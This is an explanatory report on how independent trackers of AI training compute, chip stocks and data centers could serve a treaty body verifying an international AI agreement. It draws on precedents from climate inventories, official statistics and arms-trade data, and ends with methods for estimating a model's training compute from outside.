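# Independent trackers of AI compute and models as inputs to an international AI agreement

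## What do the trackers count, and why would an AI agreement need it?

Independent AI trackers are datasets and indices, kept by organizations outside government, that record over time how much computation goes into AI models, how many AI chips exist, how large AI data centers are and how well models perform. Research nonprofits publish some of them for free, and market research firms sell others. Their makers designed them for researchers, investors and policymakers, not inspectors. But an international agreement that limited AI development would have to measure the same things, and the organization that checks compliance (the treaty body) would want independent data to compare with governments' declarations.

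As of December 2026, there is no such agreement and no treaty body. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but mention no limits on training or chips.

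Private groups have drafted international AI agreements, though governments have not. The fullest example here is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft is useful even to readers who don't share that view, because it sets specific thresholds and definitions.

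### Training runs, chips and data centers

An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, computers alter these numbers little by little until the model does well on its training data. Developers usually begin with a long run on a broad dataset (pre-training), then do further runs that shape the model for use (post-training). Each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of operations in training is the model's training compute. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s.

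Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, can together perform about 1.6×10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 989 trillion each. At that speed, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would take roughly a week, and one of 10^24 FLOP would take two years. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, maintains many of the public datasets. The largest known run on its list is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, which would take the same sixteen chips a thousand years. The actual times would be longer, because chips never run at their rated speed all the time.

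Developers use AI chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands. These are processors specialized for the arithmetic that AI models require, and the best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an Nvidia H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Because the chips are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few factories, they are much easier to count than software, so most proposals for verifying an agreement start with them.

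Chips differ in speed, so trackers convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip deliveries, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Without this conversion, a chip count can understate growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the number of TPUs shipped by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the computing power shipped doubled.

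One weakness of the H100-equivalent, which a treaty drafter would need to know about, is that its definition varies. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues defines it by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. For most chips this makes little difference, because the H100 and its rivals all run roughly twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit. But some chips have no 8-bit mode, and for these Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset substitutes the 16-bit speed. If it still divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, such a chip counts for about half as much in the dataset as it would under the MIRI draft.

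Second, a chip's usefulness depends on more than its arithmetic speed. Running a finished model, known as inference, also depends on memory and on the links between chips. According to a November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap set in H100-equivalents would not reflect that difference.

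The chips sit in data centers, whose size the industry usually gives in megawatts. Epoch AI distinguishes the power that goes to the chips alone, to the servers around them, to all computing equipment (IT power), and to the whole facility, including cooling and lighting. Suppose a site holds 100,000 chips of 1,000 watts each, or 100 megawatts of chips. Epoch AI's data center methodology uses a factor of 1.74 for many servers to cover the remaining computing equipment, which gives 174 megawatts of IT power. Cooling and other overheads multiply that by a further 1.2 to 1.4, so the whole facility needs between 209 and 244 megawatts. Someone who compared one government's chip power with another's facility power could be wrong by a factor of two, even if both governments reported honestly.

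The last basic quantity is the installed base, which is the number of AI chips that exist and are usable on a given date, as opposed to the number sold in a given period. A country might start a quarter with one million H100-equivalents in working order and buy 200,000 more. If 50,000 of the new ones are still in crates at the end of the quarter and 20,000 old ones have failed, the installed base is 1.13 million. A tracker that only added up deliveries would show 1.2 million. Epoch AI does roughly this in its sales data. It aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, and it makes no explicit deduction for retirements.

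### Three provisions and what each would need measured

The first provision in the MIRI draft limits training compute. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and post-training above 10^23 FLOP so that nobody can rework an older model on a large scale. A run above 10^22 FLOP but below the ban needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and an advance report to the treaty body with the code, data and estimated FLOP. Smaller runs are free of oversight.

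These cut-offs, known as compute thresholds, are very strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. European law already uses compute thresholds with much milder consequences. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner explains in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) that a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, and that the law presumes it poses systemic risk above 10^25.

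Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do, but they limit compute instead because developers can estimate the operations in advance, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. To enforce the limit, a treaty body would need to know the total FLOP, including post-training, of every run near a threshold. Public trackers estimate this figure from outside, usually after a model's release, from what is known about its design or training hardware. They also focus on larger models than the draft does. Epoch AI's models database reserves its "large-scale" category for models above 10^23 FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft would start monitoring.

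A second kind of provision caps or registers chips, and the MIRI draft does both. No one may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each party must hand over a register of all larger clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. Each party must update its register at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval.

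No outside tracker could produce such a register, since none has serial numbers, but trackers can estimate a total to compare it with. If a country declares far fewer chips than it is estimated to have bought, the rest are unaccounted for. Cumulative deliveries are a better comparison than the installed base, because the draft keeps broken chips in the register until the treaty body has certified their destruction.

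The treaty body would need the total for each territory, though, and ownership is a poor guide to where chips are. American cloud companies build data centers abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Epoch AI has begun to estimate where chips end up, using customs records, in its AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

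The third provision is the declaration of large data centers. Under the MIRI draft, every cluster above the 16-chip line must be in a declared facility that inspectors can reach, and there must be few enough facilities to monitor. The treaty body needs a list of sites with the location, IT power and computing capacity of each. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* is a public list of this kind, covering 96 sites with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The choice of unit would matter in a declaration, because sites can rank differently by power and by computing capacity. On Epoch's list, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power, with 1,037 megawatts against 946 for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, but Colossus 2 has much more computing capacity, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents against 818,000.

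Colossus 2 is also some 70,000 times the size of the smallest cluster that the draft would make a party declare, which has 16 chips. Sixteen chips and their servers draw perhaps 30 kilowatts, and no satellite picture will reveal them. The list is far from complete even for bigger sites. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's deployed AI compute as of early December 2026, with a 90% chance that the true share is between 30% and 79%. Such public data could help verify a rule about very large data centers. For a rule that begins at 16 chips, the treaty body would depend on inspectors, sales records and informants.

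Other proposals need some of the same numbers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that would set legally binding limits on computation, with chips reporting their own use to the agency. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* presents an earlier draft built around a single ceiling on compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead want companies to publish audited accounts, perhaps every two weeks, of how much of their compute goes to making AI more capable and how much to serving customers or to other research. Measuring that split requires company logs, which outsiders cannot see.

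Compute thresholds also need updating, because developers get more capable models from the same number of operations as methods improve. A limit that is safe one year may be too high the next. The MIRI draft lets the head of the treaty body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond thirty days requires approval from the United States and China. The draft also lets the body test new models to decide where the thresholds should be, so the agreement uses measures of capability even though on its face it regulates only hardware and computation.

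It is debatable how much an agreement would depend on independent trackers. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to already know where the large data centers are, and they list open-source research as one of many ways to find chips, alongside mandatory reporting, monitoring of power consumption and whistleblowers. The case for trackers is stronger early on. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual path in which the two governments first track their own hardware and share limited information, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. Until there are inspectors, public estimates are among the few figures that both governments can examine and neither produced.

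### The main trackers

Epoch AI publishes several trackers that are easy to confuse. AI Chip Sales estimates how many chips the main designers have delivered; The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates it to January 8, 2026. AI Chip Owners divides those chips among companies, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world's total. A third dataset, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, estimates how much compute the leading developers use, whoever owns it.

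Two more trackers, GPU Clusters and a newer list of data centers, cover computing sites. GPU Clusters grew out of the same work as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It relies mainly on company disclosures and press reports, and was last updated in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview. The data center list opened with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and uses satellite images and permits to check capacity independently.

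Several commercial firms sell similar data. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has a data center model that also uses satellite images, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the model is sold to companies and is not public. Omdia, TrendForce and IDC, which are general technology market researchers, sell estimates of server and chip shipments and release selected figures to the press.

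The remaining trackers deal with capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, described in Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), combines at least four test results per model into one score. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes an Intelligence Index, and the MIRI draft labels models with their scores on it. LMArena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. Rankings like these are called capability leaderboards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR has since had to revise the measure. The Stanford AI Index comes out yearly and takes much of its material from other trackers.

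| Tracker | Type of body | What it counts | Unit | Start | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: AI Models | Nonprofit | Over 3,500 models and their training | FLOP | Models from 1950 on | Free |
| Epoch AI: AI Chip Sales | Nonprofit | Chips delivered, by designer | Chips, H100-equivalents | 2026 (data from 2022) | Free |
| Epoch AI: AI Chip Owners | Nonprofit | Chips by owner | H100-equivalents | 2026 | Free |
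| Epoch AI: AI Chip Users | Nonprofit | Compute used by leading developers | H100-equivalents | 2026 | Free |
| Epoch AI: AI Chip Imports | Nonprofit | Where chips end up | Share of AI compute | 2026 (data from 2022) | Free |
| Epoch AI: AI Data Centers | Nonprofit | 96 large sites | Megawatts, H100-equivalents | 2025 | Free |
| Epoch AI: GPU Clusters | Nonprofit | Over 500 clusters and supercomputers | Operations per second | 2025 | Free |
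| Epoch AI: Capabilities Index | Nonprofit | Combined test results | Index points | 2025 | Free |
| SemiAnalysis | Research firm | Data centers, chips | Megawatts, chips | Varies by product | Paid |
| Omdia | Market research firm | Server and chip shipments | Units, dollars | Varies by product | Paid |
| TrendForce | Market research firm | AI server and memory shipments | Units, growth rates | Varies by product | Paid, some free summaries |
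| IDC | Market research firm | Server and AI infrastructure sales | Dollars, units | Varies by product | Paid, some free summaries |
| Artificial Analysis | Company | Test results, price, speed | Index points | 2024 | Mostly free |
| LMArena | Company, formerly a university project | User votes | Rating points | 2023 | Free |
| METR: Time Horizon | Nonprofit | Length of tasks that models complete | Human working time | 2025 | Free |
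| Stanford AI Index | University institute | Yearly compilation | Various | 2017 | Free |

### Official bodies that already use the figures

Governments already use these numbers without a treaty. Epoch AI says that the International Energy Agency drew on Epoch's work in the 2025 report *Energy and AI*, and that the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office paid for consultations. The EU AI Office helps enforce a law in which compute thresholds already have legal effect. METR provides software as well as data. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions at least one government unit among the intended users of Hawk, METR's open-source platform for running tests on models.

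In these cases officials used the trackers for analysis, advice or testing. A finding that a state had broken an agreement would need stronger evidence, because the accused state would contest every assumption. Federal Reserve (2026), a staff note, treats the data cautiously even though little depends on it. Its chart of AI computing clusters draws on Epoch AI data and Federal Reserve staff calculations. The note advises treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. A second chart, of clusters planned up to 2030, leaves China out for lack of information.

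## What would a treaty body require of a dataset before citing it?

A treaty body could cite a tracker's figure as background, such as the growth of the world's stock of AI chips in an annual report. If the figure turned out to be a third too high, the body would publish a correction. The body could also use a figure to conclude that a state holds more chips than it declared, and the state would then contest that finding. Many uses would fall in between, where a figure only gives the body a reason to question the state.

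No organization has yet had to decide whether an AI dataset is good enough for a treaty body to cite. The closest precedents come from climate policy, official statistics and the arms trade, where organizations have had to decide which figures about states to trust.

### Greenhouse gas inventories

Under the UN's climate convention, industrialized countries publish a yearly inventory of the greenhouse gases they emit and absorb. They can't measure every source directly, so they estimate, typically by multiplying a quantity such as tonnes of coal burned (the activity data) by the gas released per tonne (the emission factor).

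The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014) sets out five principles for reporting national greenhouse gas inventories. Transparency means that a country explains its sources, assumptions and methods well enough for others to replicate its estimates. Accuracy means that the estimates are not systematically too high or too low, as far as anyone can judge, and that the country has reduced uncertainty as far as practicable. Consistency means using the same methods for every year, and comparability means using the methods and formats that all the countries have agreed on. Completeness means covering every listed gas and source across the whole territory.

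An honest estimate with a wide range can be accurate in this sense, but the country has to quantify the uncertainty for individual years and for the trend between them.

If a country changes its method, it has to recalculate earlier years, back to the base year (1990 for most), and explain the change. Otherwise a new method could look like a change in emissions. The same confusion could lead to a false accusation under an AI agreement. Suppose the agreement allows growth of 20% a year, and a tracker puts a country's chips at 1 million H100-equivalents one year and 1.5 million the next. Growth appears to be 50%, well over the limit. But if the tracker's new method also picked up 300,000 H100-equivalents that it had missed the year before, the comparable starting figure is 1.3 million, and growth was about 15%, within the limit.

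Countries also have to explain gaps in their inventories instead of leaving cells blank. A country enters one code if an activity does not occur on its territory and another if it may occur but nobody has estimated it. Further codes mark figures that are confidential or that appear elsewhere in the inventory. A country may skip a source as too small to be worth measuring only if the source makes up less than 0.05% of national emissions and all such omissions together stay below 0.1%. The distinction between "none" and "not estimated" would matter just as much for AI, because when a tracker lists no large data centers in a country, readers need to know whether anyone looked for them.

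Expert teams then review each inventory. Under the UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*, the experts may not be nationals of the country under review, and that country may not nominate or fund them. They may compare its activity data with outside "authoritative sources", which is the closest the climate rules come to a treaty body using an independent tracker. When choosing these sources, they must take into account the conclusions of the lead reviewers' meetings and, if feasible, what the convention's scientific advisory body has agreed. A country will find it harder to reject a source that it helped to approve before a dispute.

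If the reviewers find a large difference that the country has not explained, they must give the country the data behind the comparison where possible. If they can't share the data, the comparison should not lead to a recommendation in their report. A similar rule for AI would keep a treaty body from acting on a commercial dataset that it is not licensed to share. The country may also reply, and if it and the reviewers cannot agree, its explanation goes into a separate section of the report. But if a country fails to answer questions or supply the necessary data, the reviewers must assume that it did not follow the reporting rules.

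The five principles reappear in the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, set out in the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). Those rules are due for their first official review by 2028, according to C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026).

But climate reviews are much less confrontational than an accusation under an AI agreement would be. The Paris rules call for a "non-intrusive, non-punitive" approach, and under the UNFCCC's *Review Handbook* reviewers mainly assess whether a country followed the agreed methods. A country could pass with an inventory that follows those methods but is still inaccurate. Before accusing a state, a treaty body would also have to know how accurate the figure it cites is likely to be.

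### The Himalayan glacier error

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments but does none of its own, so it depends on others' work much as a treaty body would depend on trackers. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC put a very high likelihood on Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate, citing a 2005 report by WWF, an environmental campaign group. The journalist Vaughan (2010) reported in *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* that the claim came from a 1999 interview with a scientist, not from the scientific literature.

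The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an international organization of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC had kept every review comment and reply, so the Council could work out how the claim got through. The Council's *Climate change assessments* reports that six experts read the section in the first draft and none criticized it. On the second draft, one expert noticed that the text had the glaciers vanishing by 2035, while the next sentence had them shrinking to 100,000 square kilometers by then. The IPCC authors noted, "Missed to clarify this one," and left the text as it was. Another expert pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors replied that they could not get the papers.

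India, which has Himalayan glaciers, also objected before publication. Its government called the conclusion "very drastic" in comments on the summary for policymakers, and asked that it be supported with a reference or deleted. The summary was cut and reworded, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

India publicly criticized the IPCC in January 2010 (Doyle, 2010, *Himalayan glacier melt overstated*). The IPCC's leaders then admitted that the estimates of Himalayan glacier melt were "poorly substantiated" and that the authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence. In the same statement, the IPCC (2010) stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century. Scientific American counted at least six reviews of the IPCC within about a year, none of which found reason to question its underlying conclusions.

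The error took up one paragraph of a 938-page volume, but it may have reduced public confidence in climate science. The InterAcademy Council cited American and British polls in which that confidence had fallen. It is hard to tell how much the glacier error contributed, because the controversy over climate scientists' leaked emails had broken out shortly before.

When the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC's procedures, it rejected a ban on citing campaign groups and other sources without peer review, because the IPCC would lose too much valuable information. In the IPCC's third assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science but only 36% in the volume on reducing emissions. The procedures already required authors to check the quality of other sources. The Council thought these procedures adequate, but authors did not always follow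 them. A treaty body would also lose valuable information under such a ban, since much of the data on chips and data centers never appears in journals.

The IPCC's current procedures, in IPCC (2018), rule out blogs, social media and broadcasts as sources, and generally rule out newspapers and magazines. IPCC authors may use reports from industry, research institutes and other organizations if they check them. When a source is not publicly or commercially available, they must file a copy, which reviewers can request and the IPCC's secretariat keeps after publication in case someone alleges an error. A treaty body could usefully extend this filing rule to public web pages, which can change at any time. The ban on blogs would suit a treaty body less well, because trackers publish many of their estimates and methods on their own websites.

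The IPCC also adopted a procedure for correcting errors, set out in IPCC (2011). The secretariat logs each complaint, and the panel's officers decide whether to pursue it. If the original authors deny the mistake, a small group looks at the text again. If that doesn't settle the matter, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three independent experts who had no part in writing the chapter. The IPCC publishes the resulting corrections or, if the sides still cannot agree, a "Contested Erratum" noting that the point remains in dispute.

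The procedure applies only to mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. It still cannot be used to bring in later knowledge, according to a factsheet (IPCC, 2024). A treaty body would need to make the same distinction. Suppose a tracker doubles its estimate of a country's chips. If a company has just disclosed its purchases for the first time, the old estimate may have been reasonable when it was made. If someone had accidentally left out a whole product line, any finding based on the old estimate was unsound from the start. The country could complain in either case, but only the second would be much evidence of how careful the tracker is.

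### Official statistics

International organizations regularly publish figures about states, and the states sometimes object. The basic standard for producing these figures is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), ten principles that the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. They call for statistical agencies to choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, publish their sources and methods, and use international definitions. Agencies may draw on "all types of sources", chosen with regard to quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents, so an official body can use a dataset that does not come from a government.

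The principles mainly concern national agencies. *Recommended Practices on the Use of Non-Official Sources in International Statistics* (2013), from the Committee for the Coordination of Statistical Activities (CCSA), gives international organizations more specific advice on data from outside government and lists seven acceptable uses. An organization may use such data as context or to check whether an official figure is plausible. It may even produce its own estimate of a national figure if the official one does not exist or is of proven poor quality. Before adopting a source, the organization should examine how the source produces its data and consider its accuracy, its independence, and whether the data are likely to remain available in later years.

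CCSA's advice gives priority to official data. A treaty body would have to depart from that advice because it cannot presume that a state's declaration is right when its job is to check it. The body could still use a tracker for the plausibility check that CCSA allows, but the check would be useful only if the tracker's number didn't come from the state.

CCSA also covers disputes. The organization first holds a technical consultation with the state, which CCSA expects to resolve most cases. If it doesn't, the organization can print the state's figure with a critical footnote, leave a gap, or print its own figure, with or without acknowledging the state's. Any of these is acceptable in a statistical yearbook, but a footnote or a gap is not enough for a treaty body that has to decide whether a state complied.

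### An independent dataset beside an official one

The arms trade has had both kinds of data for decades. The UN General Assembly set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. States are asked to report their international transfers of seven categories of weapons every year, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Many states do not report. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* counts 41 submissions in the online database at the end of September 2022 and describes a "dramatic decline" in participation. Part of the decline comes from states that no longer file a form when they have nothing to report. UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* adds that many governments have little capacity to collect the data.

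The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compiles a database of arms transfers from open sources. It covers only major conventional weapons because public information on other arms is inadequate, according to SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data*. When researchers cannot identify a supplier or recipient with acceptable certainty, SIPRI records it as "unknown" instead of guessing.

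The World Peace Foundation's *Just how big is the international arms trade?* calls the database the most widely cited source on the subject and the one generally accepted as most authoritative. The US government has published estimates too, but outsiders cannot assess some of its choices because it does not disclose its sources. A figure that others cannot examine is of little use in an argument with a state that rejects it, even though governments may well know more about arms deals than a research institute does.

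Even a respected dataset can mislead people who misunderstand what it measures. SIPRI's total for the arms trade in 2016 was 31,075 million trend-indicator values, a unit SIPRI devised to compare volumes of weapons regardless of price. The total is not a sum of money. SIPRI cautions that it did not build the database to assess the trade's financial value, and that governments have no agreed definition of "arms" for reporting that value. H100-equivalents could be misread in a similar way, because the MIRI draft and Epoch AI define them differently.

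SIPRI's success is a stronger precedent for using independent data as background than for basing compliance findings on it. The UN register does not limit how many weapons a state may buy or sell, so a SIPRI figure cannot show that a state has breached it.

### Eight requirements

These cases suggest eight requirements for an AI tracker. A treaty body could cite a figure as background if the tracker meets the first three, provided the body names the source and mentions any large gaps. Before basing a finding on a figure, it should ask for all eight, or have other evidence to make up for those the tracker fails.

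1. *Matching definition*: the tracker counts what the treaty provision limits, in the same unit. If an agreement caps the chips on a state's territory and the tracker counts those that its companies own, the state can accept the figure and still deny the breach.
2. *Documented method*: the tracker's makers publish their sources, assumptions and calculations. Without these, the treaty body cannot answer a state that calls the figure a guess.
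3. *Stated uncertainty*: each estimate comes with a range. Suppose that a state declares 1 million H100-equivalents and a tracker estimates 1.3 million, with a 90% interval from 0.9 to 1.8 million. The declared number lies inside the interval, so the estimate justifies a question but not an accusation.
4. *Reproducibility*: outsiders, including the accused state's own experts, can obtain the same figure from the same data. A well-documented method is not enough for this if the data are secret.
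5. *Fixed versions*: the treaty body can cite a dated copy that nobody will alter, along with a record of later changes. Otherwise the state may look up the figure and find a different one.
6. *Coverage of all parties*: the tracker covers each party about equally well and marks what it has not estimated. If it finds 90% of one country's data centers and 30% of a rival's, the more open country will look like the worse offender.
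7. *Known error record*: someone has compared the tracker's past estimates with facts that came out later and published the differences. A 90% interval is only the estimator's own belief about how wrong the figure might be, and a record of past errors tests that belief.
8. *Independence*: neither the parties nor the companies under measurement control the tracker's funding or results. Its data must also come from somewhere other than the declaration it is supposed to check. If both rest on the same company's statement, their agreement proves very little.

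## How is a model's training compute estimated from outside?

Few developers publish how many operations went into training their models. Epoch AI's models database has 3,731 entries, and 1,429 of them (38%) have a figure for training compute, according to its *Records*. If a developer has published the number, Epoch AI copies it. Otherwise it estimates the figure from the hardware, from the model's design and training data, or, when it knows little else, from test scores.

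### Multiplying chip-time by speed

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips the developer used by how long they ran, their peak speed, and their utilization, meaning the share of peak speed they reached in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilization in large runs at 30% to 50%.

Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is what 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips do in a day. OpenAI did not give the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, at which a V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second. It also assumed a utilization of 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the calculation is:

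2,500 chip-days × 86,400 s/day × 125×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP

With a utilization of 0.5 instead, the total would be 1.35×10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft sets the threshold for monitoring training runs at 10^22 FLOP, so the estimate for a run like this one could be above or below the threshold depending on the utilization, which outsiders had to guess.

Trackers usually have to guess the utilization figure. Only 63 entries in the database include the version Epoch AI prefers, which counts only operations that affected the finished model. Some developers report a higher figure that counts all the operations the chips performed. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later, so the higher figure can include repeated work.

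Reinforcement learning makes utilization harder to guess. The model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts takes much of the chip time and uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. In an analysis of AI companies' research and training compute, Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. For pre-training it assumed 15% to 35%, well below the range it treats as typical in its database.

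The estimate also depends on the number format, which changes a chip's peak speed. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on a single V100. They did not report the format or whether they used the chip's special circuits for matrix arithmetic, and these unknowns could change the estimated total by a factor of four.

### Counting the operations

An outsider who knows a model's design and the amount of training data can count the operations directly. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model multiplies once and adds once for every parameter, which makes two operations. This forward pass produces the model's prediction. A backward pass then works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, so the total is six per parameter per token:

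training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The amount of data therefore matters as much as the size of the model. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) applies the formula to several unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5×10^22 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3×10^23 FLOP, above the threshold.

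The formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The correct total is 3.6×10^24 FLOP. Using all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4×10^25 FLOP, fifteen times too much, and would wrongly place the model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

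The formula also leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, though this usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed count.

Meta disclosed enough about an earlier model, Llama 2-70B, for Epoch AI to use both methods. Meta used 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which at 312 trillion operations per second and 40% utilization comes to 7.7×10^23 FLOP. The model's 70 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens give 8.4×10^23 FLOP, about 1.1 times as much. Across 23 models in Epoch AI's database with enough information for both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a larger factor, about 1.4 on average.

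Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that avoids guessing the utilization. Erben and colleagues prefer chip-time for regulation, because developers know their own utilization and are usually less protective of it than of a model's design and dataset size. Erben and colleagues would still have developers report both figures, since a large gap could mean a mistake or an omission. A treaty body could ask for both too, if the agreement gave it the power to demand them.

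### Working backwards from test scores

When outsiders know neither a model's design nor its hardware, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that shows how scores rise with compute, using many other models whose training compute it knows. It then reads off the compute at which the curve matches the model's own score. As a check, it holds back some scores and sees whether the results remain reasonable. It may also consider how many chips the developer probably had.

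Estimating compute from test scores only works if the developer turned compute into scores about as efficiently as the developers of the comparison models. Epoch AI therefore tries to choose similar models. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient. But efficiency can improve suddenly. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o to reason through problems at length. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A curve fitted to models without reasoning training would have greatly overestimated o1's compute. The curves also flatten near the top, where a small difference in score can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

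Erben and colleagues suggest using the same relationship to check declarations, by investigating models that score unusually well for the compute their developers report. This could help a treaty body choose which developers to question, but the body could not tell from a high score alone whether a developer had hidden some compute or found a better training method.

Estimates based on a company's past practice can also be wrong. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern.

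### How sure an outsider can be that a run crossed a threshold

Epoch AI gives its entries confidence labels, which have stood for 90% intervals since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate for a "Confident" entry (written ±3x), a factor of 10 for a "Likely" entry (±10x), and a factor of 31 for a "Speculative" entry (±31x). The interval for a Speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore runs from 3.2×10^24 to 3.1×10^27 FLOP. Each label describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameter count and dataset size, which is usually the compute.

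Epoch AI can rate an estimate Confident even if it had to guess the utilization, because utilization usually falls within a narrow enough range. Ambiguities like those over MedBERT can lower the rating to Likely. Estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time are usually Speculative. The GPT-4 estimate is Speculative because Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports.

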